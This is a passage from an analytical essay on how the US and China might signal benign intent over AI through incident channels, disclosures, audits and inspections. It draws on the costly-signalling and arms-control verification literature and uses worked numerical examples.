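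A leader could also appeal to voters who oppose military AI altogether. Kydd similarly suggested that leaders might publicly support a pacifist ideology, which would make aggression politically damaging. Yoder replies that the same voters would stop the government from standing up to other hostile countries, so relying on their support would harm even a benign leader.

Reputation may be a better safeguard. Trager describes a model by the political scientist Anne Sartori in which a state caught bluffing loses credibility for a time, so states have a reason to be truthful when a lie would gain them little. The strength of this incentive depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false promise would gain a hostile state 10, and getting caught would lose it 40 in credibility. It will lie if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A rival would struggle to detect a breach of the pledge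 on nuclear weapons, because it would have to examine the software in the other side's chain of command. A promise to report AI accidents is easier to check, since some accidents leave traces on the rival's own computers.

When the United States and China agreed to their AI dialogue in September 2026, they also made a promise of this second kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council announcing a channel for communicating about incidents. But the two governments left the terms vague. On 17 November, before the talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

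Without an agreed threshold, a government that hides an accident can claim that it wasn't serious enough to report, so its rival learns nothing from its silence. If the two governments agreed to report every intrusion by their AI systems into a network in the other country, a victim that traced an unreported intrusion would know that the other side had broken its promise. A voluntary report about an accident that the rival could never have discovered might be even more revealing. If the accident happened in a secret weapons programme, a hostile government would have the most to lose by reporting it.

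### Friendly acts with other motives

Even a costly gesture may fail to persuade if the receiver can't tell why the sender made it. Yoder calls this problem issue ambiguity. States have aims on many issues, and some issues matter much more to a particular rival than others. The rival is uncertain what the sender wants on each issue and how much the sender cares about it compared with the rest. A friendly act might therefore mean that the sender shares the rival's most important aims, or only that the sender wanted something else.

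Kydd once suggested that states could build trust with a trade treaty and then move on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that this assumes a state is equally cooperative on every issue. A government may keep a trade treaty because it needs the trade, and still plan to overturn the military balance.

Unfriendly acts can be just as ambiguous. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States has much less to fear from a China that cares about national identity than from one that wants to control shipping, but the two might behave in much the same way for years. A hostile state can exploit this uncertainty by claiming the less alarming motive, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

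States that are openly bargaining have less reason to hide their priorities. In earlier work, Trager found that a government that admits it would give way on a minor issue is more believable when it refuses to give way on a major one. Yoder argues that this does not apply to reassurance, because a hostile state trying to look benign gains by hiding which issues it cares about most.

Chinese companies' releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, illustrate issue ambiguity. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. An American official might take such releases as evidence that China has nothing to hide, but free models also attract developers and draw customers away from American companies that charge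 for theirs.

Suppose 80% of both benign and hostile governments would let their companies release a strong model for commercial reasons alone. Half of the remaining benign governments would allow it to reassure their rivals, and none of the remaining hostile ones would. Then 90% of benign governments and 80% of hostile ones would allow the release, so a rival who thought a government 30% likely to be benign should raise that estimate only to 33%. If only 10% had a commercial reason, and half of the other benign governments still wanted to reassure, the figures would be 55% and 10%, and the estimate should rise to 70%. Benign governments without a commercial reason are equally likely to want to reassure in both cases, but a release is weaker evidence of that wish when most governments would allow it for commercial reasons.

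A hostile Chinese government would probably have allowed the real releases too, since they spread Chinese technology abroad and need not include anything from a military laboratory. American companies also publish weights. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models. When companies in both countries publish weights for profit, the releases are weak evidence of either government's intentions. A release that lost money and had no strategic use would be stronger evidence.

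The talks between Washington and Beijing have a similar problem, because either government might be cooperating on AI in the hope of a better trade deal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September. At the summit a few days later, they also agreed to continue working through a new Board of Trade, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If either government kept the AI channel working through a bitter dispute over tariffs, the trade explanation would become less plausible.

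### Choices that governments make at home

Roseanne McManus and her coauthors favour certain domestic policies for building trust. A rival cannot easily exploit these policies, because most of their costs and benefits do not depend on what the rival does.

This matters most to states with very little trust. At a trust of 10%, suitable first steps in Kydd's game ranged only from 0.20 to 0.25 in size. If the first step is a domestic reform that a benign government would like for its own sake and a hostile one would dislike, the reform must still meet the lower limit but can be as large as the benign government likes.

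Few reforms clearly separate benign governments from hostile ones. A foreign government would probably learn very little from a law limiting the use of AI in hospitals. It might learn more if judges and the press could examine military AI projects, because officials planning an attack would have more to fear from publicity. But a corrupt government might hate such scrutiny even if it had no hostile intentions toward its neighbours.

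A reform doesn't have to be liberal to reassure other states. When Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Egyptian communists in 1958, American officials became keener to repair relations with him, because they cared about whether Egypt was likely to side with the Soviet Union. Similarly, a new law on AI might reassure one rival and alarm another, depending on what each fears.

A rival may also learn something from remarks that a leader makes mainly for voters. At the time of the September summit, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The remark did nothing to reassure China, so officials in Beijing had little reason to suspect that he made it for their benefit. That made it fairly good evidence that he wanted the United States to stay ahead, though not of what he would do with the lead.

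### Four kinds of cost

The first extended treatment of costly signals in AI was *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described four ways for a sender to make its words or actions costly, and applied them to military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of language models. A signal is informative only if its cost would fall harder on a hostile state, and the last column below addresses whether each kind of cost would do so.

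| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Would a hostile state lose more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | Yes, if someone would notice the breach and punish it |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | Usually not, since both types spend about the same |
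| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Yes, if it has projects to hide |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some later | Models whose workings people can interpret more easily | Probably not, since both types benefit from understanding their models |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender will suffer a loss if it backs down or fails to keep its word. That is a good test of whether a government will stand by a commitment, but it does not test whether a hostile government would have had more to lose by making the same commitment. A new testing laboratory may cost a billion dollars without being evidence of benign intent, because a hostile government would also want to know what its own models can do.

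Statements about democratic AI show that a costly signal can fail to reassure. CSET warned that American statements linking AI to human rights and privacy could cause a rift with partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. The statements are therefore costly, but China's leaders may see them as criticism of their own system and feel more threatened.

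Since 2023, Yoder's work has given reasons to doubt that a public promise to a rival can tie a leader's hands, which weakens the case for the cheapest of the four signalling methods. Governments have also acted on some of the possibilities CSET discussed. Its 2023 report cited the benefits to the United States of a direct line to Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and three years later Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The September agreement did not provide for counting chips or verifying what data centres were doing, which are the installment costs that a hostile state with hidden projects would find hardest to bear.

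Companies also publish more about their most advanced work than governments do, so a rival that wants evidence about American AI will find much of it in company documents.

### Whether a company can signal for its state

A rival can learn about a government from a company's disclosure only if the government had some influence over that disclosure. Suppose a company would publish its test results whether its government was benign or hostile, and the government could not stop it. The rival would learn about the company's models, but it should not trust the government any more or less.

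A company's disclosure is better evidence of its government's intent if the government could have blocked it. Suppose benign governments would allow 90% of such disclosures and hostile ones 50%. A rival that thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is benign should raise that estimate to 44% after seeing one. The rival also has to know that officials reviewed the disclosure, because otherwise it can't tell whether they allowed it or overlooked it. A law requiring companies to disclose would be a clearer signal, since the government itself would have made the choice.

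CSET observed that companies' incentives may differ from those of their home countries, and that officials and executives are more credible when their messages agree. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, adds that customers, competitors and regulators may each interpret the same disclosure differently. A company's declaration of ethical principles can show that its intentions are good only if companies that make such declarations behave better than those that don't. A foreign government has to judge this with less knowledge of the company, from a document written mainly for other readers.

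On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's leaders then proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested judging this by a measure closely related to pretraining loss.

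A government planning to surprise its rivals with a sudden lead would have preferred to keep this acceleration secret, so the disclosure is more informative than a pledge that any government could make whatever its intentions. But a government that wanted to frighten its rivals into making concessions might have welcomed the disclosure. Yoder contrasts reassurance, in which states try to look compatible with their rivals, with coercive bargaining, in which they try to look determined to get their way. Proof of rapid progress could serve either purpose. OpenAI also had its own reasons to publish, since the figures might impress investors and support its proposed yardstick.

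Patell and Guest think three beliefs could lead a rival to war. The OpenAI figures bear mainly on one of them, that the United States is on course for a decisive advantage. They do not show whether it would use that advantage to trample other countries, which is the fear that matters most. A Chinese official who believed the figures but still distrusted Washington would have good reason to be more worried than before.

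Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own figures on the same measure and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. These disclosures help a rival that judges American progress by counting chips to see how much its count could miss.

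The exchange is better evidence about relations between the two companies than about American intentions towards China. It resembles reciprocal disclosure, since one company published its figures and a competitor answered within two weeks, but both are American and each was trying to influence how the industry measures progress. Either might have published the same figures under a government with aggressive plans, unless that government had stepped in.

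### Outside auditors

The US government has been more directly involved in a plan for outside audits. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

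A hostile government would want these audits for much the same reasons as a benign one. Neither wants a company to lose control of its models or have them stolen, and a government that planned to use those models against a rival would have even more reason to make sure they followed orders. The plan may well make American AI safer, but China can infer little from it about how the United States intends to use that AI.

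The audits would be more informative if the auditors also examined work for the armed forces and published their findings. A government preparing an attack would have strong reasons to resist this, while a benign one would mainly worry about revealing its defences. Washington would also have to make the audits compulsory, because a company that volunteers can later withdraw and leave the government free of blame.

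Chinese officials may doubt that an auditor dependent on American clients would report anything that embarrassed Washington. Trager describes a model by Kydd in which an unbiased mediator is more effective than a biased one when mistrust causes the conflict. If the same holds for auditors, Beijing would more readily believe a firm from a country that neither side regards as an ally, and an American government with something to hide would be less willing to let that firm in.

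## What does transparency cost the state that opens up?

A government with no plans to attack anyone can still have good reasons to keep its AI systems closed. Foreign inspectors may copy its methods or find faults in its defences, and its companies and voters may resent the inspections. A hostile government would face most of the same losses. Opening up persuades a rival only if it would hurt a hostile state more than a benign one, so the rival has to work out how much each loss depends on the intentions of the state that opens up.

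### The technical lead

If the United States let Chinese testers read the training records of its best model, they might find a method that halves the computing needed to train such a model. They could use that method as soon as they got home, and the United States could never take it back.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of what such secrets are worth, since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka put the gap at about three months in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures may understate the lead. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions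 developers cannot see in advance.

Much of the host's lead probably comes from its methods. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and a rival can copy an algorithm far more quickly than it can build a data centre. If methods accounted for three months of a four-month lead, testers who learned them all would cut the lead to one month, but inspectors who only counted chips would barely reduce it.

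Losing a lead probably hurts a hostile state more than a benign one. Both value the lead as insurance against a rival they do not trust, but the hostile state also hopes to use it to get its way. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes cooperation that helps a rival catch up from cooperation that advances both sides equally. A state that wants to be the only one with a new capability would object even to equal progress, but a benign state might not. However, a state that is behind has no lead to lose, and a badly frightened benign government may be as unwilling to give up its lead as a hostile one.

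A government that leads its rival by a few months could limit the damage by showing only models that are a year old, because the rival would already have better ones. But this gives up so little that a hostile government would be willing to do it too, so it would not signal benign intent.

### Weaknesses that a rival could attack

Inspectors who came to check how much computing power a data centre has would also see its hardware and security systems. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the inspectors could learn about vulnerabilities in the hardware, and that a rival engaged in joint work might plant a backdoor, a hidden way to get into a system later.

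Disclosing even small technical details can make an attack possible. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, which show an attacker where the flaws are, but had not yet delivered them to users. A government might try to prove that it uses its AI for defence by showing a rival the flaws its model has found in the country's power grid. Unless it had already repaired those flaws, it would be showing the rival where to attack.

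This cost is about equal for benign and hostile states, since both suffer when someone attacks their power grid. It may be higher for a benign state that has neglected its defences because it did not expect a war.

States have accepted serious exposure before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But satellites could probably have found many of those sites anyway, whereas they cannot detect a flaw in a data centre's software.

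### Bargaining power

A state that opens up can lose the benefit of being thought stronger than it is. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how weak it was. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the Admiralty's 1932 warning that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise of help against a German attack if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

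Transparency can also reveal that a state's AI programme is weaker than its rival believed. A rival might make concessions over chip exports because it believes that a government's best AI model could shut down the rival's ports. If the rival's testers then found that the model fails against well-defended networks, the concessions would stop. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a state will already have revealed any fact that would improve its bargaining position, so whatever else inspectors discover can only weaken that position.

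A hostile state has more to lose from transparency if it uses its reputation to extract concessions. But a benign state may depend on an exaggerated reputation to deter attack. Britain had no plans to attack France, yet it thought inspection would be dangerous. A rival should therefore not assume that a government protecting its reputation means harm.

### Third parties

Information that a state shows one rival may reach others. If the United States gave China a report on the attacks that an American defensive system fails to detect, Russian spies might steal it from Beijing. A state that let inspectors confirm it had stopped building AI tools for cyberattack would also have fewer ways to respond to a different enemy. Yoder argues more generally that military restraint leaves even a benign state more vulnerable to third parties.

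How much a state loses by opening up depends mostly on how many other enemies it has, and hardly at all on what it wants from the receiver. This can mislead the receiver, because a benign state surrounded by enemies may keep its systems closed while a hostile state with safe borders may open up. Confidential visits are less dangerous than publishing model weights, which any government can download.

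### Commercial losses

AI companies would have to let foreign officials see unreleased products, and perhaps pause expensive training runs while inspectors examined the machines. A competitor in the rival country might learn about a company's planned products six months before customers did. Baker found similar worries in nuclear negotiations, where states wanted to protect commercial secrets, avoid disruption and keep their industries competitive.

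A company that loses customers loses the same revenue whether its government is benign or hostile, so the cost should be about equal for both types of state. A benign state could lose more if most of its AI work is commercial and a hostile state's is in military laboratories, which have no customers to lose. A government could compensate its companies, but rivals would learn little about its intentions from this, because either type could afford to do it.

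### Opposition at home

Critics of arms control in Washington would object to an opening even if it gave away no secrets. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that American officials avoid confronting rivals that break agreements in order to protect the diplomatic process, and keep honouring agreements long after their rivals have stopped. A president who invited Chinese inspectors into American data centres would face much the same accusation. Yoder adds that publics tend to value their country's reputation for resolve, and are more likely to punish leaders for concessions than for shows of strength.

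Patell and Guest respond to the objection that reassuring an adversary is an undeserved concession. They argue that the United States would do it for its own benefit, because a preventive war would do the country enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. This is a good answer to critics who see a real risk of war, but many critics of openness think weakness is the greater risk.

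Officials may also resist inspection to avoid embarrassment. Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet political leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An agency that had spent billions on a model that didn't work might resist foreign testers as hard as one hiding a secret weapon.

This cost probably falls harder on a benign leader, who has to persuade the generals that the risk is worth taking. A hostile leader can privately tell them that the visit is a trick to gain time. The balance of opinion can also change. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead a state to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, even though it expects its rival to cheat.

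### What only a hostile state has to lose

These losses alone would do little to distinguish a hostile state from a benign one. The main difference is that a hostile state may have attack plans that inspectors could discover or disrupt. The invented figures below show how the losses might add up for a state that admits its rival's inspectors to all its large data centres.

| Loss from admitting inspectors | Benign state | Hostile state |
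|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | 3 | 4 |
| Weaknesses that a rival could attack | 3 | 3 |
| Bargaining power | 1 | 2 |
| Exposure to third parties | 1 | 1 |
| Commercial losses | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition at home | 2 | 1 |
| Exposure of plans for an attack | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 18 |

The benign state would lose 11 by admitting inspectors, and the hostile state would lose 12 if its plans were not exposed. If a trusting rival's concessions were worth 10 to either type, neither would admit the inspectors. If they were worth 14, only the benign state would, because the hostile state would also lose from having its plans exposed. But the rival may not have that much to offer, or may not dare to promise it to a state it does not yet trust.

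### Why honest states hesitate

Yoder argues that this is a common problem in reassurance. A leader who means a threat loses nothing by making it publicly, but a state that really wants peace can seldom show it without losing something. It can reduce its forces, pass up an easy conquest, accept an arms control agreement or do without offensive weapons even when they work best. If the state faces other threats, each of these can make it less safe, even if it is honest.

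Contributing to international institutions is costly too, so even a benign rising state may let a stronger one pay for them. Yoder gives the example of late nineteenth-century Britain, which struggled to tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy. If China declined to help fund an international AI testing centre, Washington would similarly struggle to judge its intentions, because China might only be saving money.

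Benign states may offer only weak signals, which hostile states can easily copy. Suppose a government can either show a rival its old models or give it full access to its new ones. A benign state would lose 2 by showing its old models and 12 by giving access to its new ones, while a hostile state would lose 5 and 25. If the rival's trust is worth 10 to either type, both will show their old models and neither will give access to its new ones. The rival then can't tell which type it faces, even though each step would hurt a hostile state at least twice as much as a benign one.

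Defensive technology sometimes lets a state signal benign intent with less sacrifice. If the best weapons are defensive and a rival can tell them from offensive ones, a benign state can buy only defensive weapons and lose nothing. Yoder notes, however, that many hostile states would then buy them too, because they work best. AI may not allow this choice, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both to repair them and to exploit them. A government that limited itself to a model too weak to attack would also get worse repairs.

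### Openings that alarm a rival

Transparency can also make a rival more dangerous by revealing the sender's strength. Fear of a decisive lead could prompt the rival to attack preventively, even if the signal has convinced it that the sender's intentions are good.

A rival might see a 20% chance that the sender is close to a decisive strategic advantage and a 30% chance that the sender is benign. If the two are independent, the rival sees a 14% risk (20% of 70%) that the sender is both hostile and close to a decisive advantage. The sender then opens its laboratories. The rival now sees a 77% chance that the sender is benign, but its testers are so impressed that they put the chance of a coming advantage at 80%. The combined risk has risen from 14% to about 18% (80% of 23%). If the opening had raised the chance that the sender is benign only to 36%, the combined risk would have risen to about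 51% (80% of 64%).

Other research also suggests that transparency could alarm a rival. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may conceal its military strength, even if this leads to war, because an opponent that knew about it would take effective countermeasures. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival has less reason to attack a superintelligence project if it thinks it can win the race itself. Transparency that showed the rival it was hopelessly behind would remove that reason not to attack.

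Evidence of weakness has the opposite effect. If the testers had found that the sender was far from a decisive advantage and lowered their estimate from 20% to 5%, the danger would have fallen below 4% even with trust unchanged. But the sender would also have lost whatever bargaining power it had gained from its rival's exaggerated fears.

A state that is ahead in AI might begin with evidence about its intentions that reveals little about its strength. For example, before letting anyone test how capable its models are, it could show who has to approve their military use. The rival would still have to check that officials followed the approval rules.

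### How much openness is safe?

Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason arms control is rare. States could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm, and could in principle let each other check, but often any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side would be too dangerous for the other.

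In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other decides how to respond. The first condition for a deal is that secret cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, it is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. S is the most the deal can offer the state for keeping its promise, G is what the state would gain from the new weapons compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, since it forfeits S if the attempt succeeds and so becomes visible, or if it fails and is detected.

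If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 65 and k is 1, cheating brings an expected gain of 5.5 and an expected loss of 1 + 9τ. The transparency requirement is then that monitoring have at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt.

The second condition, the security requirement, limits openness. If the inspectors learn too much, their government will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If that happened above a detection rate of 70%, any rate between 50% and 70% would work. If it happened above 40%, no deal would be possible, although both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show that without the security problem, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

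Their theory concerns negotiated agreements, in which good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. A state that opens up voluntarily faces the same danger from what visitors learn, but no agreement restrains those visitors. A benign state may therefore refuse to open up, even when doing so would have proved its good intentions.

Iraq shows how badly a rival can misread a state's refusal to open up. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended, so its intent was not wholly benign. It still obstructed inspectors, because thorough inspections would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons,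 and this misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

Underestimating how often countries without banned weapons obstruct inspectors can make obstruction look like much stronger evidence of guilt than it is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a country has no banned weapons, and that 80% of countries with such weapons would obstruct inspectors, compared with 10% of countries without them. Obstruction would then lower the observer's 30% estimate to 5%. If 60% of countries without the weapons would in fact obstruct inspectors, because inspections threaten the ruler's life, the estimate should fall only to 24%.

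The same problem could arise with AI. A government that uses the same data centres to track dissidents and train military models would have two reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for closed states, which have more secrets near what inspectors want to see. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be weaker evidence of hostile plans than an American refusal.

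Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the Cold War, and the great powers between the world wars, three cases that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. They also respond to scholars who blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. They argue that hawks can block agreements because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. That seems right for much of the Cold War, but it cannot explain why some critics would reject a deal however good the monitoring was.

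### How far AI fits

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Katzke and Futerman use a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. If the technology is also everywhere, close examination reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

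Battleships were easy to limit between the wars because spies could see them under construction and tell them apart from merchant ships. AI in general is very hard to limit because the same language model can summarise medical records in a hospital and intelligence reports at a missile base. An inspector might have to read the data to find out which it was doing, and would then learn what the records and reports said. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

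They are more hopeful about transparency in projects to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. A government could also train the system well away from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets.

This depends on superintelligence requiring an unusual amount of computing power. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced that amount, or if developers could spread the training across many sites. Kaplan's figures suggest that the first possibility is a serious concern, because the Claude models typically needed less computing power than outsiders had guessed. A rival relying on satellite pictures of data centres could misjudge what was happening inside them.

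Inspectors could correct the error by studying the algorithms, but what they learned would also help their own country catch up. As algorithms become more important, inspectors learn less about a programme without seeing them, and the host risks more by revealing them. The largest training projects are probably still easier to inspect than AI in general, but by a smaller margin than Katzke and Futerman supposed in 2024.

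### Inspections that protect secrets

The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, offers one way around the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then decided it could not accept them in its own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

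Something similar might work for AI chips. Baker discusses built-in mechanisms that could check whether large training runs follow agreed rules while protecting the users' data and software. Such a mechanism might confirm how much computing a training run used without showing inspectors the code. In 2023, these mechanisms still needed more research.

Bucknall and colleagues explain why letting inspectors confirm a claim is usually safer for the host than letting them explore a system. If a host truthfully says it trained a model on a certain dataset, it already knows what inspectors will learn by checking. If it lets them search freely, they may find abilities that the developers missed. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, limited what visitors could learn by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

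Rivals would need to trust the equipment, since anyone who helped design it might have built in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws. A host might worry more about being spied on than about being cheated, and would want to examine the inspectors' devices before allowing them on site.

Another option is for a trusted outsider to see the secrets and report only the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes such an arrangement with Anthropic. METR reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. It received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public could not see. Two rival states would both have to believe that the outsider was honest and that the other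 side's spies had not infiltrated it, which would be hard after the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq.

Where these methods work, they can make a signal possible by reducing the losses from sending it. In the earlier table, a benign state lost 11 by admitting inspectors and a hostile one lost 18, so neither would do it for concessions worth 10. The inspectors could instead use a device that measures all the computing in the country's large data centres but hides the training methods, the security systems and the companies' products. If this reduces the benign state's loss by 5, to 6, and the hostile state's by 6, to 12, only the benign state will admit the inspectors. The hostile state would still lose more than the concessions are worth, because the device would expose computing it was using to prepare an attack.

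If the host can choose which data centres the device measures, the rival learns nothing about the host's intentions, even if every measurement is accurate. The benign state still loses 6, but the hostile state can move its secret project to an unlisted site and avoid the further loss of 6 from having its plans exposed. Both types then lose only 6, so both accept the inspectors in return for concessions worth 10.

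Baker reports that an early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors of an AI programme could work without reading the code, but they would need a way to find undeclared computing. They would also have to look for it at smaller sites as better algorithms reduce the amount of computing a dangerous project needs.

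## Can a hostile state fake openness?

A hostile state could let inspectors into its listed data centres while its secret project continues in an unlisted one. In the last example, moving the project cost nothing, but in practice governments have to spend money on secrecy. The more it costs to hide a project, the more a rival can learn from an inspection that finds nothing wrong.

### The price of keeping a secret

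*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models how hiding hostile plans can make them less effective. A government that plans to exploit a rival has to involve officials, soldiers and engineers, and outsiders may learn what they say to each other. The government can lower this risk by telling fewer people and watching them more closely, but people who can't consult each other make worse plans. For instance, a secret AI project might have to do without the country's best researchers because their colleagues would notice their absence.

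Yoder and Spaniel argue that a state's continued friendly behaviour is evidence of good intentions, provided that outsiders would have had a fair chance of noticing a plot. Earlier work on reassurance treated such behaviour as cheap talk. In their account, a state that is secretly plotting has to undermine its own plans to keep up the act, while a state with no plot gives up nothing. Their historical case is Germany's conduct in July 1914.

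In the model, the sender decides whether to defect, which means starting a plan against the receiver. If it defects, it also chooses a level of secrecy, s, between 0 and 1. The receiver either notices the plan or sees nothing wrong, then decides whether to contain the sender. Containment defeats any plan, but it does the receiver some harm even if there was no plan.

A plan at full strength is worth 1 to the sender, and secrecy reduces this to 1 − ks. Here k is the cost of secrecy, not the cost of cheating that it stood for in Coe and Vaynman's condition. The plan goes unnoticed with probability s(1 − v), where v is the transparency of the sender's country, also between 0 and 1. If the receiver contains every plan it notices and relaxes when it sees nothing, a plan earns the sender on average

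s(1 − v)(1 − ks)

before subtracting the sender's own cost of defecting. Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for “Costly Concealment”* (2022) shows that the sender does best with s = 1/(2k), which gives an expected gain of (1 − v)/(4k).

With k = 1, the sender chooses a secrecy level of s = 0.5. Complete secrecy would make the plan worthless, and with no secrecy the receiver would certainly notice it. At 0.5, the plan keeps half its value. If transparency is 0, the plan also has an even chance of going unnoticed, so on average it is worth a quarter of its full value.

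Now suppose every state loses 0.2 by staying peaceful, perhaps because it gives up a chance to expand, and the loss from defecting is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across states. A state whose leaders or voters dislike aggression would be near the top of that range. A state defects if its loss from defecting is less than 0.2 plus the expected gain from a plan. At transparency 0, the expected gain is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.45, so 45 states in 100 defect. At transparency 0.8, the expected gain falls to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.25, so 25 in 100 defect.

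| Out of 100 states | Transparency 0 | Transparency 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 55 | 75 |
| Defect, and the receiver notices | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Defect, and the receiver sees nothing | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a secret plan when the receiver sees nothing | 29% | 3% |

Transparency deters 20 of the states from defecting, and the receiver notices 90% of the remaining plans instead of half. The number of exposed plans happens to be the same in both columns, so a receiver that judged countries only by how many of their plans were exposed would miss the difference between them.

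The percentages in both columns hold if containment does the receiver between about 0.145 and 0.5 of harm. A plan at half strength does the receiver 0.5 of harm, so if containment did more harm than that, the receiver would sometimes tolerate a plan it had noticed. If containment did less than about 0.145, which is 29% of 0.5, a receiver at transparency 0 would not always relax after seeing nothing.

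AI could itself reduce the damage that secrecy does to a plan. Secrecy is damaging because many people have to work together on the plan, and AI agents might take over much of that work. If k fell to 0.5, the sender could keep a plan completely secret and still retain half its value. At transparency 0, 70 states in 100 would then defect undetected, so the receiver would have to put the chance of a secret plan at 70%. At transparency 0.8, that chance would be about 8%. (Both figures hold for containment costs between 0.35 and 0.5.) A government that automates its laboratories may therefore have to be more transparent to reassure its rival.

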